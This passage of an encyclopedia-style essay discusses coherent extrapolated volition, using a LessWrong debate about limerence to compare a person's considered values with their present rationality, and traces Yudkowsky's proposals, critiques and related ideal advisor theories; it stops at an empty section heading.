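# Coherent extrapolated volition and conflict between a person's considered values and present rationality

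## A dispute about limerence and rationality

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a goal for a future AI far more capable than any human. The AI would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky meant the proposal for humanity as a whole, but the idea also fits a single person. It then raises the question of whether a choice can be rational by a person's present standards and still go against what that person would want after full reflection.

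In 2022, two writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, argued about a version of this question using the example of limerence. Limerence, a word the psychologist Dorothy Tennov coined in the 1970s, is an involuntary state of intense romantic longing for a particular person, with intrusive thoughts and a strong wish to be wanted in return. The Marginalian's *Love and Limerence* (2021), an account of Tennov's research, describes the state as at odds with rationality and so fixed on one person that not even the most beautiful rival can compete.

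### Raemon's argument

The exchange began when Raemon, in *Limerence Messes Up Your Rationality Real Bad, Yo* (2022), warned readers against trusting their own judgement while infatuated. The post draws partly on Raemon's own experience. Someone had seemed amazing, but after a week and a little distance, Raemon found that train of thought silly and compared the episode to the effect of a drug.

The central claim is more exact than that, and it borrows an image from Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007). Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one of them holds a diamond. The owner of box B hires a clever arguer, who first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in B's favour. A curious inquirer lists the signs for both boxes first, then writes an estimate at the bottom. The two pages may read much the same, but only the inquirer's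 conclusion depends on the signs, and through them on what is in the boxes. The arguer's conclusion was determined by who paid, and nothing written above it afterwards can change that.

Raemon thinks mutual infatuation puts people in the arguer's position. A graph in the post shows two people who like each other climbing a curve as their attraction builds. The vertical axis is labelled "irrationality", but Raemon suggests that "bottom-line-is-written-ness" would be better, because people far along the curve do not necessarily choose wrongly. They become increasingly likely to form a couple, whether or not it is a good idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cool-headed person would start a relationship 60% of the time when it would go well and 10% of the time when it would go badly. The decision to start one is then decent evidence that it will go well, since it is six times as likely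 in the good case. Far along Raemon's curve, both figures might be 95%. The decision would then be no evidence at all, although it could still be right.

Raemon uses the term Limerence Event Horizon, after the boundary around a black hole, for the point beyond which anyone who does not endorse the relationship needs more and more willpower to stay out of it and becomes a worse judge of how much control they still have. People with more practice in managing their emotions reach this point later. Raemon is more alarmed by an earlier part of the curve, where judgement is only subtly warped. It is like having had one drink, when a person is only slightly impaired but may well decide to have another. Raemon twice believed that someone was at a safe emotional distance, and a romance followed both times. One worked out fine, and the other was among the greatest mistakes of Raemon's life.

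Two remembered cases are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, and Raemon makes no strong claim about that. The advice is therefore modest. When two people have a good reason to stay apart, such as one being married, having recently hired the other, or being in the middle of a project that the distraction would harm, Raemon suggests keeping more distance than feels necessary, because it is easier to think clearly from there.

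Raemon does not oppose falling in love. Raemon writes that CEV has "decent odds" of treating limerence as a core human value, and warns that people who try to detach themselves from their basic drives will probably suffer for it later.

Raemon also offered an evolutionary story, in which evolution gave humans abstract reason and then added a hard-coded override to make them pair off and raise children. In the comments, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that nobody has observed such an override. People infer it because most humans behave alike in similar situations, which Turner thought was a poor inference. Raemon replied that "hardcoded" had meant something less specific, and conceded not having thought much about the mechanism. This hardly weakens the graph, which describes how judgement behaves whatever the cause. Another reader reversed the story, saying that for evolution, raising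 children is the default and building rockets is the override that humans have imposed on themselves. Though half joking, this reply raises the question of whether the feeling or the reasoning is the override.

### Valentine's reply

In response to Raemon's remark about CEV, a commenter named Valentine argued that Raemon treats the disruption of rationality as bad because Raemon assumes that rationality ought to run a person's life. If the person's own CEV includes limerence, Valentine argued, their present reasoning works against something they would care about on reflection, and when infatuation disrupts that reasoning, it exposes a fault in their current rationality. Valentine held this view even for cases where limerence is damaging someone's life in ways that their reasoning, left alone, would have dealt with successfully.

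The argument depends on Valentine's distinction between two aims. One, "locally pointwise convergence", is to make each choice agree with a person's current guess about what they would ultimately want. The other, global alignment, is to bring their life as a whole into line with what they really would want. If the current guess leaves something out, a person can follow it at every step and never reach global alignment. Reaching it may require making a serious mess of things for a while, so that the parts of themselves they now endorse can connect with parts they do not yet know they want to value.

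Valentine also objected to relying on thought itself, arguing that strong feelings can corrupt choices through thoughts only in someone who bases choices on thoughts. Valentine instead recommends training the ability to stay with sensation before thought begins, using the same awareness that lets a person tell that a mathematical proof has "clicked", and says LessWrong's style of rationality neglects this skill almost entirely. That may be a fair description of the forum's habits, but it does not fit the forum's official definition of rationality, since Yudkowsky (2009), in *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, explicitly includes urges, hunches and wordless intuitions. Valentine's alternative also leaves Raemon's worry largely unanswered, because a person slightly past the line may be just as wrong about what their sensations mean as about what their arguments prove.

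Raemon replied to the first point that a person can want to live in a world with limerence, and want to be in love, without thinking that any particular episode matters much, or matters more than the other things they value. Similarly, someone who treasures friendship may be right to skip a particular dinner, and skipping it does not show that they misunderstand friendship. Raemon conceded to Valentine that some people drawn to LessWrong have a warped relationship with limerence in general, and may need to make a few predictable mistakes to grow.

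Valentine agreed about particular episodes, but said the point was that someone who discovers that an infatuation conflicts with other things they care about has found a place where they are out of line with their own CEV. Valentine argued that suppressing the feeling in favour of whatever their current model recommends would not bring them into line. Trusting love blindly would not do so either, though Valentine did not think LessWrong readers were in much danger of that.

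So by the end Valentine is defending a diagnosis and has not said what the infatuated person should do tonight. Even the diagnosis depends on a premise that the exchange never supports, which is that better understanding would remove the conflict or at least change it. In Raemon's reading, a fully reflective person would value both love and the marriage, or both love and the project, and would sometimes have to give one up. A conflict like that involves no error, and the fact that it hurts does not show that better understanding would change it.

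Another reader raised a difficulty for both of them. Some facts about a partner take longer to learn than it takes to reach the event horizon, so people are fully informed only once they are past it, and by then the two have also changed each other. Raemon answered that the advice concerned the surrounding situation and very obvious facts about the other person, and did not call for thorough vetting before every romance. This answer defends the advice but leaves a problem for anyone trying to work out what they would want if they knew more and thought better, because in love the knowledge tends to arrive together with worse thinking. Jacob Falkovich (2025), in *Coupling for Decouplers*, cites the title of Raemon's post as a symptom of what is wrong with rationalist thinking about romance. He goes further, arguing that people do not know beforehand what they want in dating and that a relationship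 changes what they want.

### Decision and volition

Much of the dispute depends on the words "want" and "rational". Yudkowsky illustrates the first with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Fred decides to take box A, but in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want volition, meaning what a person wants once their mistakes have been corrected, as opposed to what they decide now.

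Yudkowsky describes in several ways what goes wrong if a helper simply hands over box A. Fred will be disappointed, and will look back and wish for the other box. Fred wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and box A was only a guess about where that was. Fred would also have chosen box B if he had known the facts. These tests all give the same answer about diamonds, but they can give different answers about love. A person who would have refused a relationship, given full information at the start, may be changed by it and look back on it gladly, so the relationship passes the test of hindsight but fails the test of prior knowledge.

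The disagreement between Raemon and Valentine can be framed as whether limerence is more like the error in Fred's story or the goal. The two are easy to tell apart in Fred's case, where the error is his guess about the box and the goal is the diamond. If limerence is an error, correcting it brings people closer to their volition, but if it is part of the goal, correcting it takes something away from them. Yudkowsky adds the complication that people may want things they do not want to want. An infatuated person can wish the longing gone, and a cautious one can wish they fell in love more easily.

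From here on, a person's "considered values" are what they would care about after reflection that they accept as sound. The definition requires their acceptance because hypnosis or exhaustion can also change what people care about.

### Three senses of "rational"

In one of Raemon's examples, a manager is falling for someone she has just hired. Whether it is rational for her to pursue the relationship depends on which of three meanings "rational" has.

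The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the standard definition of rationality in its most familiar sense: a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. If the manager's main end is a well-run team, and she believes that a romance would wreck it, she has an instrumental reason to hold back. Yudkowsky instead defines instrumental rationality as systematically achieving one's values, and pairs it with epistemic rationality, making one's beliefs more accurate. He adds that anyone who says X is the rational thing to do but Y is the right thing is almost certainly using one of those words in a different sense from his. By that standard, a way of thinking that reliably makes a person lose what they value is not rational, so Valentine's thesis comes close to being true by definition. The interesting conflict appears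 only with what can be called present rationality, which is choosing what best serves one's goals as one now understands them, given what one now believes.

Rationality can also mean having attitudes that fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who intends to buy groceries today, believes that this requires getting on the bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. Something is wrong with that combination whether or not the groceries are worth buying. The manager is in the same position if she intends to keep the relationship professional, believes that this means no more late dinners, and goes on planning late dinners. Failing to take the means one believes necessary is a kind of incoherence, so this sense of rationality overlaps with the instrumental one. The manager could easily restore coherence by giving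 up her intention to stay professional, and infatuation tends to lead people to make that kind of change.

In the remaining sense, being rational means responding to reasons. A gambler who bets his life savings on a horse race is irrational in this sense even if his beliefs and intentions are fully consistent, because there are strong reasons against the bet. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip call this reasonableness and argue that the distinction between it and coherence is fundamental. Other philosophers reserve the word "rational" for coherence, or think that the two are ultimately the same. A manager whose attitudes are all consistent may still be unreasonable if she has clear evidence that the affair will end badly for a subordinate.

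Philosophers also disagree about where reasons come from, and this bears directly on Valentine's argument. On one theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a person ought to do whatever would best satisfy their strongest present intrinsic desires, taken as a whole. A value they would acquire only after long reflection then gives them no direct reason to act today. If reasons instead come from what is valuable independently of desire, such a value might give them a reason today, provided that reflection had led them to something really worth wanting.

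### Three questions in one

Raemon and Valentine's exchange contains three questions, though they argue as if there were only one. An answer to one does not settle the others.

One question is what the extrapolated self, the hypothetical person who results from the added knowledge and reflection, would value. Both writers are willing to suppose that this person would value limerence, but neither says whether that means the capacity for it, the experience of it, or a life organised around it.

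Another question is whether the person's present reasoning is mistaken, and if so, where. The manager may be wrong about the facts, wrong about her own goals, or right about both and facing a real loss whatever she chooses. Raemon's graph and Valentine's reply could both be correct about the same person at the same time, because the graph concerns how infatuated people reach conclusions and the reply concerns the goals that their calmer reasoning serves.

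If the manager's considered values and her present reasoning do diverge, she has to decide which to act on. She can't simply follow her considered values, because she has no direct access to them and must estimate them with the mind she has now. If Raemon is right about the curve, an infatuated person's estimate of what they would want on reflection may also have been settled before they began to reason.

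## How coherent extrapolated volition is defined

Under CEV, a machine would make the estimate that the infatuated manager has to make for herself. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes what a superintelligence should aim at and leaves aside how to build one. He expected designing it to be harder than choosing its goal, and warned readers that arguing about the goal is easy, fun and distracting.

Yudkowsky tried to define a question about human beings that the machine could answer for itself, instead of having programmers write down a few good principles for it to follow. He had two objections to such a list. First, human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a machine given ten principles, even good ones, would disregard everything else. It might, for instance, keep people safe but take away their liberty. Second, moral views change. People once considered slavery normal, and he thought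 some practice of his own day might look as bad in hindsight.

### From a person to their volition

Yudkowsky calls any procedure for working out a volition a "dynamic". Its input is the machine's information about a person, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, and about everything else, such as where the diamond is. Its output is an account of what the person wants. A procedure that models Fred as replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves would also be a dynamic, so the definition has to specify which changes to Fred leave an answer that is still his.

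The machine approximates an ideal procedure of adding knowledge to Fred's mind, having him think for a year, and looking at his opinions after he has grown up for another fifty years. It predicts the outcome without doing any of this to the real Fred, and where it cannot predict a single result, it keeps a range of them.

The simplest clause of the definition is "knew more". The machine keeps Fred's goals and way of deciding the same, corrects his factual beliefs, and works out what he would then choose, which is box B instead of box A. Even this can go wrong if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is mistaken, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. In that case, correcting his belief does not clearly establish what he wants.

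"Thought faster" gives a person more time and ability to think, rather than more facts. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought they would see, and prefer, a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to cover thinking better as well as longer, and notes that the less a person understands their extrapolated wish, the further the extrapolation has moved from the person it started with.

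The condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" can remove a desire altogether. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. The machine examines the history of Fred's mind and finds that he wants Steve dead because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being who hates no one. Fred will eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but the machine predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will outlast this discovery and strengthen over the years. It then finds that if Fred hated less, he would disown the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is Fred's decision but not part of his volition.

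Unlike in the diamond case, new facts might not change Fred's decision about Steve, because Fred, like the clever arguer, reached his conclusion before his reasons. Instead, a standard Fred already holds and a wish he already has about himself remove the decision. If Fred were proud of his hatred, this clause would give the machine no ground for taking it away. The case is also easy because Fred's moral beliefs, hopes and future growth all point the same way. When someone has not decided what kind of person to be, Yudkowsky expects that this one uncertainty may affect hundreds or millions of other decisions. In other cases, the wish to be better makes a person easier to predict. For example, someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

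The phrase "had grown up farther together" brings other people into the extrapolation. Fred would not develop normally alone in a padded cell, so the machine has to model how people influence one another. Yudkowsky wants this partly for accuracy and partly because he thinks some social forces make people nicer. The people concerned could judge that other influences, such as the pull of the most appealing trash-talk television show, are not worth including.

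The next part of the definition concerns agreement. "Converges rather than diverges" is about prediction. Where humanity's future depends on decisions that people have not made yet, the machine should leave the options open and wait for those decisions. "Cohere rather than interfere" is about whether different people's wishes add up or cancel out.

The last two clauses let the people in the model revise the method. Under "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the machine checks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count towards his volition before it works out what that volition is. The manager, for example, might not want her longing to count. Under "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", the result of the extrapolation can rewrite or replace the whole procedure.

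This looks circular, because it is unclear which Fred decides what counts. Yudkowsky answers by putting the steps in order. He points out that nobody can learn what "flongy" means by asking which definition they would choose if they were flongier. Similarly, the machine cannot start from a wiser Fred, because it would already need a definition of wisdom. It can start from a Fred who knows more and thinks faster, use that Fred's definition of wisdom to make him wiser, and repeat, tracking how far he has moved from the original. This breaks the circle only if the machine can determine what "knowing more" and "thinking faster" mean without first judging what is good. Yudkowsky later conceded that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term.

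### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to describe how an extrapolation can become unreliable. He calls them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. There is no spread if someone will definitely want a banana tomorrow, but there is some if the chance is 30%, whether the outcome depends on quantum randomness, facts nobody knows, or a calculation too long to carry out.

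Muddle is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about the banana if they would not want it once they had it, but would complain indignantly if they did not get it. A person who longs for someone only while they are out of reach is muddled in the same way. Even if the machine could predict both reactions with certainty, it would still have no consistent wish to act on.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the actual person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, but would then find the conclusion obvious in hindsight. Yudkowsky puts Fred's change of heart about Steve here, though he suspects that people who could routinely edit their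 own minds would consider it short. At long distance, the actual person would find the wish incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous. Yudkowsky advises people to stay at short distance when they extrapolate their friends, but thinks other precautions are appropriate for a superintelligence.

People can already have some wishes about a question they are far from being able to answer. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. To learn what code Fred would want an AI to run, the machine would have to extrapolate him through years of education, so the answer has great distance. It also has great spread, because different possible Freds would write different programs. But Fred already would not want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

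### How wishes add up

CEV acts only on wishes that cohere. Coherence increases as more people actively want something and as they want it more strongly, whether through emotion or settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively oppose it, though muddled opposition counts for less. A majority therefore doesn't always prevail. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula for weighing these factors.

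He does offer reasons to expect agreement. Much disagreement comes from different guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, or impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. Each clause of the definition should remove some of it. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, while goodwill accumulates. In his example, Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, so their wishes pull in opposite directions, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other like the photons in a laser.

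Extrapolation could bring people into agreement, but it is unclear how much they would agree. Yudkowsky admits that 80% of humanity might remain selfish even after extrapolation and vote to shut out the other 20%. He would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because he thinks that would amount to programmers taking over the world. He also guesses that if he wrote ten rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

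The machine needs little agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures, but far more to steer humanity into one narrow future. A warning can come from very distant selves, whereas the machine's confidence in steering should fall off much faster as distance and spread grow.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the distant selves turn out not to care, people will have sacrificed very little by protecting some cheesecakes, but a great deal by devoting their lives to them.

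Rewording a command as a veto, so that "leave him" becomes "do not stay", doesn't change how the rule treats it, because the rule depends on how much of the future a wish leaves open. A ban on everything except one outcome is still a command. The rule stops being useful when a person has only two options, because forbidding one then means requiring the other. If the manager must either begin the affair or give it up for good, she cannot use the asymmetry to decide.

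### A starting point that may replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", meant to find out what solution people want, which may not be CEV. Once the machine has an adequate estimate of humanity's volition, it can work out what people would want to replace CEV with. That might be a better method of extrapolation, a legislative procedure, a constitution, or something that is not an AI. The programmers would not have to get everything right the first time, as long as their first version could identify a better one. He starts from humanity as a whole because a collective procedure could later hand decisions over to individuals, but he sees no way to move from an individual procedure to a collective one.

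He distinguished this from CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement in which the extrapolated volition keeps shaping the world. He imagined a small set of background rules for that arrangement, similar to laws of nature, that people could understand in a reasonable time. He kept such rules out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses and might be hard for people to remove later.

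Two days after writing his essay on CEV, Yudkowsky declared it already obsolete and said that, for all he knew, he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005. These remarks give some basis to the common claim that he abandoned CEV almost as soon as he had published it. LessWrong's wiki entry on CEV used to repeat a version of this claim, but as of April 2026 it no longer does. But Yudkowsky also explained what had gone wrong. He had been conflating the initial dynamic with the place to live, which have different design requirements.

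The correction affects the rules about coherence and influence, including the strong veto. Those rules produce compromises, and Yudkowsky now worried that always requiring compromise could leave the system stuck near the programmers' first attempt. He moved the rules to the place to live, and would let them into the initial dynamic only if they did not make it harder to reach a better system. The cheesecake rule is one of the rules he moved, so it is not a fixed part of CEV. He did not change the clauses about knowing more, thinking faster and being better people.

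Yudkowsky was still referring readers to the essay in 2008, in *What I Think, If Not Why*. That post describes the AI's task as superposing the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole human species, meaning the settled views people might reach by reflection, and writing new code that has the most coherent support among them. The new code would then overwrite the AI. A commenter on the post complained about 2004 documents that were labelled obsolete when they were written.

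The procedure could work as designed and still produce something terrible. As a safeguard, Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted and either approve or veto it. The judge could not change the outcome, because Yudkowsky thought anyone with that power would in effect rule the world.

However, a good outcome might horrify the judge. Yudkowsky imagined an American of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He left open whether the theory of safe AI would require a judge. If the first attempt failed, he would allow the programmers about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over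 the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits, and he thought anyone who needed that many attempts was incompetent.

### The restatement on Arbital

Around 2016 Yudkowsky restated the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. He reduced the changes to three. People would know everything the AI knows. They would think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments. They would also know themselves perfectly and have more self-control or more power to change themselves. The AI would then do what most people would predictably want after these changes.

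The page illustrates added knowledge with a friend who asks you for orange juice when the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you think your friend would want it if they could see inside. The example for added arguments is someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The example for the third direction, which Yudkowsky calls reflectivity, is a campaigner who wants to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness. The campaigner would change their mind after seeing a printout of their own emotions, which would show a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

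Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion page, counts a change of mind only if it comes from arguments that meet standards the person would endorse. Otherwise, the changes that count might include one caused by a pattern of rotating spirals that in effect hacks the brain. A related argument is that giving someone a pill that makes them want to kill does not make killing right.

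The definition has changed in two ways since 2004. None of the three directions corresponds to "had grown up farther together", and self-knowledge and self-control have replaced the wish to be a better person. The second change matters more for limerence, because Fred's wish to be without hatred concerns what to care about, whereas self-control is the power to make one part of the mind obey another. On Arbital, Yudkowsky acknowledges in a parenthesis that this raises the question of which parts of the self ought to control which others, but he does not answer it.

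The answer seems obvious for Fred and Steve, because almost everyone would side with Fred's conscience against his hatred. Raemon and Valentine disagree about the answer for the manager. If the machine gives her more self-control, and self-control is defined as her plans governing her longing, then Raemon's view is already built into the extrapolation. The result could not be independent evidence that her considered self would hold back.

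### When wishes do not cohere

In a remark on LessWrong, Yudkowsky explains that "coherent" refers to the parts of an extrapolated volition that the AI should act on, not to a prediction that human wishes will agree. Where a person or a species could settle on any of several outcomes, the AI should keep acceptable routes to them open and not interfere with the choice.

If incoherence affects only some matters, the AI stays out of those. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but their tastes in pizza toppings would still differ after any amount of reflection. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

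Yudkowsky accepts that if incoherence appears everywhere, humanity may not want anything in the relevant sense. The machine must not force an answer. When spread and muddle grow too large, it should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down safely. The programmers might then try another reasonable definition of "want". They may try only a few definitions, must look only for coherence, and must stop at the first that is good enough. A Last Judge would check the result. Yudkowsky would accept, for instance, varying how far the machine extrapolates, trying two possible orders of steps, and then giving up.

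By the time of the Arbital page, he had become more suspicious of any result in which the procedure fails completely. If a procedure finds no sense in which people want to avoid becoming paperclips, he thinks someone has probably chosen a silly procedure. He appeals to what helping means, since someone could help a starving crowd that disagrees about almost everything by bringing each person a pizza they currently like. The argument is persuasive about emergencies, but less so about questions on which people's deepest commitments conflict, because a helper may have nothing to offer that would help everyone.

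A single person's preferences can also be incoherent. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because onions would have to score both higher and lower than mushrooms. Experiments in behavioural economics have produced circular preferences like these. An experimenter can produce them by choosing three items so that each pair draws attention to a different quality.

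He suggests several ways of helping such a person. The helper could offer all three toppings at once and see which the person picks, measure which one they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza is not poisonous. The suggestion closest to extrapolation is to work out what the person would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle. If the answer depends heavily on how the helper explains this, the helper should go back to one of the simpler methods. It would be less helpful to refuse to deal with the person, to give them green peppers because those are the helper's own favourite, or to give a vegetarian pepperoni because it would taste best.

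These methods can give different results. The topping a person picks from three may not be the one they enjoy most, and Yudkowsky does not rank the simpler methods. The choice of method matters little for pizza, but it could matter more when someone is choosing between a marriage and an infatuation. Measuring enjoyment could favour one and asking the better-informed person could favour the other, and both would still be recognisable attempts to help.

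### Advice against trying it first

On Arbital, Yudkowsky presents CEV as the ideal goal for an autonomous superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident they can aim it at a complicated target. He suggests that the first powerful AI should do something much simpler, and that people could agree in advance on CEV as the goal for a second. CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission to carry out on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. The goal also involves recursion, and even understanding the instructions might require an AI that has already learned what people mean by them.

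A large part of CEV's appeal is that people who disagree about values could agree to it in advance. Yudkowsky compares them to two scientists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, and both would dislike a compromise, but they could agree to have the AI work out the mass from the evidence by sound methods. A reader commenting on the page replies that people also disagree about the method for CEV. One person wants equal weight for everyone alive, another wants weight in proportion to present influence, and another wants to include everyone who has ever lived. The commenter sees none of these as an obvious point of agreement. The electron comparison doesn't address this objection, because the scientists already share a method.

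In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note about a more technical flaw. The page had drawn on Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which participants bargain and use their limited influence on whatever matters most to them. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in Bostrom's original version, each participant has a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Suppose that 1% of participants sincerely want hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, and that any other winner would bring about the good future. For an ordinary participant, the random draw has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. Ordinary participants would give up the entire future to avoid it, so the 1% could demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the random draw as a starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who could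 miss the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that humans of ordinary intelligence probably should not have been trying to.

Yudkowsky has not given up the idea. *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online material for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes CEV as their attempt to answer the title's question and includes it among ideas they like. They would extrapolate the volition of all living humans, because they think people with different views could most easily agree on that default. They also say the aim need only be to solve enough problems to avoid catastrophe. But they consider the subject a distraction for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal, and because arguing over what to do with a superintelligence makes it look like a prize worth racing for.

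By 2026, people on LessWrong often used "CEV" to mean the considered wishes of one person. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026), the LessWrong writer Habryka imagined Putin with everything he wanted, no need to hold on to power, and the freedom to learn any fact and make himself wiser. Habryka guessed that this would probably lead to a world of flourishing people, but allowed that humans might diverge radically as they reflect. The title of a reply the following month, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), states the opposite view. Nobody can run the extrapolation, so both sides are guessing from what people are like now. In the comments on Habryka's post, one reader argued that cruelty is part of the default set of human values and might survive reflection. Another replied that people can reliably discard part of that default set when they think it over.

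## Extrapolating one person instead of humanity

CEV is a goal for a machine that serves everyone, but much of its definition concerns a single mind. Yudkowsky explains several of its clauses using only Fred, who could be given more knowledge, more time to think or more of the character he wishes he had without considering anyone else's opinion. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (2013) call the extrapolated volition of one person Personal CEV. They think humanity's CEV may depend on it, because a machine might have to work out what each person would want before it could find what people agree on.

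### Agreement within one person

The clause "had grown up farther together" still partly applies. The machine still has to model the manager's friends, rivals and new employee, but their wishes now affect the result only as far as she would care about them.

Extrapolating one person relies on agreement among that person's possible later selves rather than agreement among different people. After ten years of thought, the manager might be unwilling to trade her work for any romance, or she might wish she had taken more risks, and she might reach either view by steps she accepts as sound. The machine can act on what her possible selves agree on, but it should keep her options open where they disagree.

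Some of Yudkowsky's reasons for optimism about extrapolating humanity do not apply to extrapolating one person. He expected hatreds to cancel out across humanity, but when the machine extrapolates a single person, there are no opposing hatreds from other people to cancel theirs. Only that person's own wish to be rid of the hatred can remove it. He also thought a population might be easier to predict than a person. The machine might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, and still be unsure whether any particular person would. If the machine also has to avoid models so detailed that they become conscious, he thought this might limit its accuracy about individuals but still allow it to extrapolate humanity's volition.

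### Why Yudkowsky starts with everyone

Yudkowsky accepts that an arrangement based on individual volitions might be a good outcome. He objects only to starting with one, because he sees no way to get from it to a collective process. An AI that grants everyone their own wish needs rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when one person's wishes affect another's. The programmers would have to write those rules, and no single person's volition could change them. For instance, the programmers would have to decide whether chimpanzees count as individuals, and they would have to get it right the first time because the decision would be permanent. A collective process could leave that decision to humanity's volition.

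Yudkowsky also gives the example of a six-month-old baby. The idea that the baby should become an adult comes from its genes and its parents, and he doubts that it exists anywhere in the baby's mind. An AI that extrapolated only what it found there might produce an immensely capable infant who never became an adult. Similarly, people with Alzheimer's disease might have no wish for what others would call rescue. These cases are a problem for Personal CEV itself, whatever an AI starts with, because the person's mind may lack the wishes that most people would expect it to respect.

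A reader, Christian Rovner, worried that starting with everyone would let a majority coerce the rest. Rovner wanted a minority's idea of inalienable rights to govern only that minority. Yudkowsky answered that building this into the AI would still mean choosing libertarianism for humanity. But he conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting process that allows coercion, and his appeal to caution does not change that. He was unsure, and wanted a first step that humanity could reverse. If individual processes could turn into collective ones but not the other way round, he would start with individuals.

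Rovner said he thought he understood but was still uncomfortable. He had good reason to be, because individuals regain their independence only if the collective process returns it to them. If most of extrapolated humanity preferred to keep control of a minority, which Yudkowsky admits could happen, that minority could not reverse the first step.

This dispute is about what a powerful AI should do first. It does not settle whether extrapolation is a reliable way to find out what is good for one person, which philosophers had been discussing for more than a century.

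### From Sidgwick to Railton

On the simplest desire theory, what is good for people is whatever they want. This gives the wrong answer for someone who wants to drink from a glass and doesn't know it contains bleach. In 1874 the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered a correction, on which a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Sidgwick wanted the person to grasp how each outcome would feel as well as what would happen.

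In 1971, John Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life, defining a person's good as the plan they would choose after careful reflection on the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. In 1979, Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated and vivid exposure to relevant information, a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. According to Mark Murphy's *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), Brandt's ideal person knows only the facts established by the science of the day. John Harsanyi's 1982 version requires all the relevant facts, the greatest possible care in reasoning, and the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. If Raemon is right about what infatuation does to judgement, that last condition would exclude it.

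In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. Murphy compares Railton with Sidgwick and Brandt and finds that only Railton relies on second-order wants, or wants about one's own wants. Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) named this family of views "Ideal Advisor" theories. The name fits Railton's version best because his informed self advises someone else, the uninformed person.

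### Film times and the conditional fallacy

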